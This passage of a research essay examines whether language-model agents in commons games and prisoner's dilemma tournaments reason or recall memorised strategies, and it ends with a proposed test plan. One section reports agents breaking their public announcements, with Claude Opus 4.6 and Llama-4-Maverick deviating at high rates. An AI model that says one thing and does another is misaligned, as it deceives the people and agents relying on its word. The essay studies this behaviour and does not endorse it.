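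Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the extra line kept many groups from collapsing without changing any payoffs. A selfish agent may still take as much as it can if it expects the others to, and GovSim doesn't record what agents expected before the first harvest.

Hardin's story has the least support, but GovSim can't rule it out because all three settings are standard examples of a commons. Recognition at least did not lead to ruin. GPT-4o survived most often, and a later release of it was among five models in *The PIMMUR Principles* that all recognised GovSim's purpose.

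Today's frontier models can easily do the arithmetic that many of these older models got wrong, so poor forecasting is a less likely reason for them to deplete a lake's fish. If they conserve the fish, they may be calculating how much they can safely catch or following advice about sustainable fishing.

### Broken promises in a newer commons game

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a commons game in its study of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. Five agents each take between 0 and 5 fish per round for ten rounds, and the lake collapses if they take too many. Each round, every agent writes a private plan, announces to the others how many fish it will take, and then chooses how many to take. The study reports how often agents deviated from their announcements but not how often the lake collapsed, so it can't show whether newer models avoid collapse.

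Llama-4-Maverick broke its announcement in 10.2 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 broke its announcement 95 percent of the time in the first round and 41 percent by the end. Claude's first-round rate can't be a response to the other agents' catches, since it had not seen any yet. The rate fell after Claude saw results, which makes a fixed script unlikely. Shi and colleagues caution that such changes could come from prompt-dependent rules of thumb rather than from strategic learning.

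An agent can break its announcement without acting greedily. In another of their games, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal. Llama broke 98.4 percent of its announcements in that game, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. In the commons game, an agent could likewise break its word by taking fewer fish than it announced.

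The prompts may also have encouraged the behaviour. In the planning stage, each agent states what it will do and, separately, what it will say in public, which could suggest that the answers should differ. A useful control would be to ask only for the planned catch.

### Early evidence from the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Language-model studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma had the same difficulty telling strategy from habit. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. When asked about the rules, the history and the score, the models answered most questions correctly.

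An opponent of this kind never reacts to what the model does, so defecting earns more in every round. The models were not told this, but they had 100 rounds in which to infer it. All three still cooperated more when their opponents cooperated more. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 percent of the time with opponents that ever defected, but almost always with one that never did, although it could have exploited that opponent without punishment. This caution is understandable because, until the model defects, an opponent that always cooperates looks the same as one that would respond to a single defection by defecting forever.

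The models' play most resembled two strategies: always cooperating, and cooperating until the first betrayal and then defecting forever. It did not resemble Tit for Tat, so the models were probably not just repeating the most famous answer.

Fontana and colleagues also found that Llama 2's behavior depended on how much of the game's history its prompt contained, an effect unrelated to incentives or memory of the literature. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds. It kept defecting if the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but with the full history it gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. A researcher who tested only the full-history prompt might have concluded that Llama 2 was recalling a lesson about forgiveness.

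### Tournaments with an uncertain end

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in the style of Axelrod's. Six began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, one OpenAI model and one Google model. Over five phases, everyone played everyone else, and strategies that scored well gained copies at the expense of the others. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0.

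The tournaments differed mainly in the chance, given in the prompt, that a match would end after each round. When that chance is 75 percent, a player can expect only a third of a round more on average. Defecting against a partner who would punish it forever then gains 2 points immediately and loses about two-thirds of a point later, so a player scores less by cooperating, the strategy recommended in the literature for long games.

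| Chance of ending after each round | Expected later rounds | Cooperation, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 3 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini switched to defection in the shortest games and grew from 2 copies to 16. GPT-4o-mini kept cooperating and had died out by the third phase. The seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was the most forgiving. After its partner exploited it, Claude cooperated again 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 9 percent for Gemini.

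### Three arguments for reasoning over memory

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning, not just remembering, because they faced new situations, played in different styles and gave written explanations that fitted the game.

The situations were certainly new, since the opponents included random players and other language models, and nobody knew when a match would end. A model could not have relied on a published sequence of moves, but it can remember a rule. Tit for Tat takes one line to state and works against opponents that nobody has studied. Ten of the players in these tournaments were simple programs that followed similar or slightly more complicated rules. In the tournament with the newer models and a 10 percent chance of ending, five of those programs scored more points per move than either language model. Coping with a new opponent is therefore poor evidence that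 a model is reasoning.

The difference in styles is better evidence, but only against the idea that every model retrieves the same answer. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini may have recalled different lessons or picked up different habits in training, which could also explain the wide spread between models in SILICA's dilemma. GPT-4o-mini's style looks more like memory or habit than reasoning, since the model hardly responded to the chance of the game ending. Payne and Alloui-Cros themselves suggest that it might have taken from the literature the idea that cooperation is best.

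Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models label about 3,200 of the players' written reasons for their moves. Roughly 94 percent of Gemini's reasons mentioned how long the game might last. In one from the shortest games, Gemini calculated an expected length of four rounds, when the correct figure is 1.33. It then named Tit for Tat, praised it as nice, retaliatory and forgiving, and cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that Gemini would probably have defected if it had used the right figure, as it did in almost every other case, so its reasoning must have shaped its choice.

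That is plausible, but Gemini was also plainly recalling something, because those three adjectives are the standard description of Tit for Tat in writing about Axelrod's tournaments. Gemini seems to have recalled a strategy along with the condition for using it, then checked the condition incorrectly. An agent can recall a strategy and still adapt it, so evidence of adaptation doesn't rule out recall.

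A researcher could test whether the written reasons affect the model's choices by editing them. If Gemini has written "four rounds", the researcher can change this to "1.33 rounds" and let the model continue from there. If the model then switched to defecting, that would show that the number affected its choice, which a correlation between reasons and choices can't show.

The best evidence in the study is that Gemini's cooperation fell from 77 to 2 percent as the chance of the game ending rose. This rules out any remembered lesson that ignores the future, though Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Gemini could still have been following a remembered rule to defect when a game is nearly over, which is also in the textbooks.

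Changing both the payoffs and the chance that a match ends would be a harder test. Suppose a match has a 60 percent chance of ending after each round, and the agent knows that its partner will answer any defection by defecting forever. With the usual payoffs, defecting gains 2 points now and loses an average of 1.33 later, so defecting scores higher. If mutual cooperation earns 4 points instead of 3, defecting gains 1 point and loses an average of 2, so cooperating scores higher. An agent that only remembers that defection is the right choice in short games would defect in both cases.

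### A proposed test plan for a commons sandbox

The following plan is a proposal, not a published protocol. It combines recognition probes and retold stories with changes to the rules, using four versions of a game like GovSim's fishery. Each version has five agents, 12 rounds and a discussion after every harvest. The agents are not told when the game will end.

| Version | Rules | What pays |
|---|---|---|
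| Lake | The GovSim fishery | Restraint, if the others also hold back |
| Bakery | Five bakeries draw dough starter from a shared vat, which doubles each night up to 100 litres and dies below 5 | The same as in the lake |
| Restocked lake | A hatchery refills the lake to 100 tons every month, whatever the agents leave | Catching everything |
| Separate ponds | Each fisher has a pond of 20 tons, which doubles each month up to 20 and dies below 1 | Catching 10 tons a month |

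The bakery is the retold version. The restocked lake looks familiar, but the hatchery makes restraint a losing choice. An agent that takes 10 tons a month from the restocked lake earns half of what it could. Agents acting out Hardin's story would take large catches from that lake, but so would agents reasoning from the payoffs, so the separate ponds are included to tell them apart. An agent that empties its own pond gets 20 tons once instead of 10 every month, and other agents' behaviour gives it no reason to do so.

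The researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Run a recognition probe on every prompt in a separate conversation, starting with an open question. If the model calls the bakery a tragedy of the commons, write a different story or treat unchanged behaviour as uninformative.
2. Check that the model understands the rules. After a catch of 60 tons from a full lake, for example, the next month should start with 80 tons in the ordinary lake and 100 in the restocked one.
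3. Write ten wordings of the lake prompt that differ only in layout and sentence order. This is the meaningless-change control, and none of the explanations below predicts a difference between the wordings.
4. Write ten prompts for each of the other versions, including ten different stories for the retold one. Run five groups on each prompt and analyse the first harvest separately.
5. Repeat the runs in which agents ruined the resource, adding a table of next month's stock for each possible total catch. If the ruin stops, poor forecasting was probably the cause.

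The researcher should write down these predictions before the first run:

| Explanation | Lake | Bakery | Restocked lake | Separate ponds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting out Hardin's story | Ruin | Less ruin | Large catches | Ruin |
| Repeating advice on sustainable fishing | Restraint | Less restraint | About 10 tons each | Restraint |
| A general habit of restraint | Restraint | Restraint | About 10 tons each | Restraint |
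| Poor forecasting | Ruin | Ruin | No clear prediction | Ruin |
| Reasoning from the payoffs | Restraint or ruin | Same as the lake | Requests of 20 tons or more | About 10 tons each |

The last row shows that the ordinary lake can't settle the question, because holding back and depleting the lake can both be reasonable, depending on what each agent expects from the others. The restocked lake and the separate ponds remove most of that uncertainty.

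Forty prompts with five groups each make 200 runs. Piatti and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a full 12-month run with GPT-4o cost about $5, so the main part of the plan would cost about $1,000 at that price. A researcher with less money could run only the first harvest for most prompts.

Suppose the agents' first catch in the lake averages 10 tons, ranging from 9 to 12 across the ten wordings. They take 17 litres each in the bakery, 11 tons in the restocked lake and 10 tons in the ponds, and they answer the questions about the rules correctly. Agents reasoning from the payoffs would have asked for at least 20 tons from the restocked lake, and a general habit of restraint would have carried over to the bakery, so these agents are most likely repeating advice about fishing. If they had taken only 10 litres each in the bakery, a general habit of restraint would be the better explanation.
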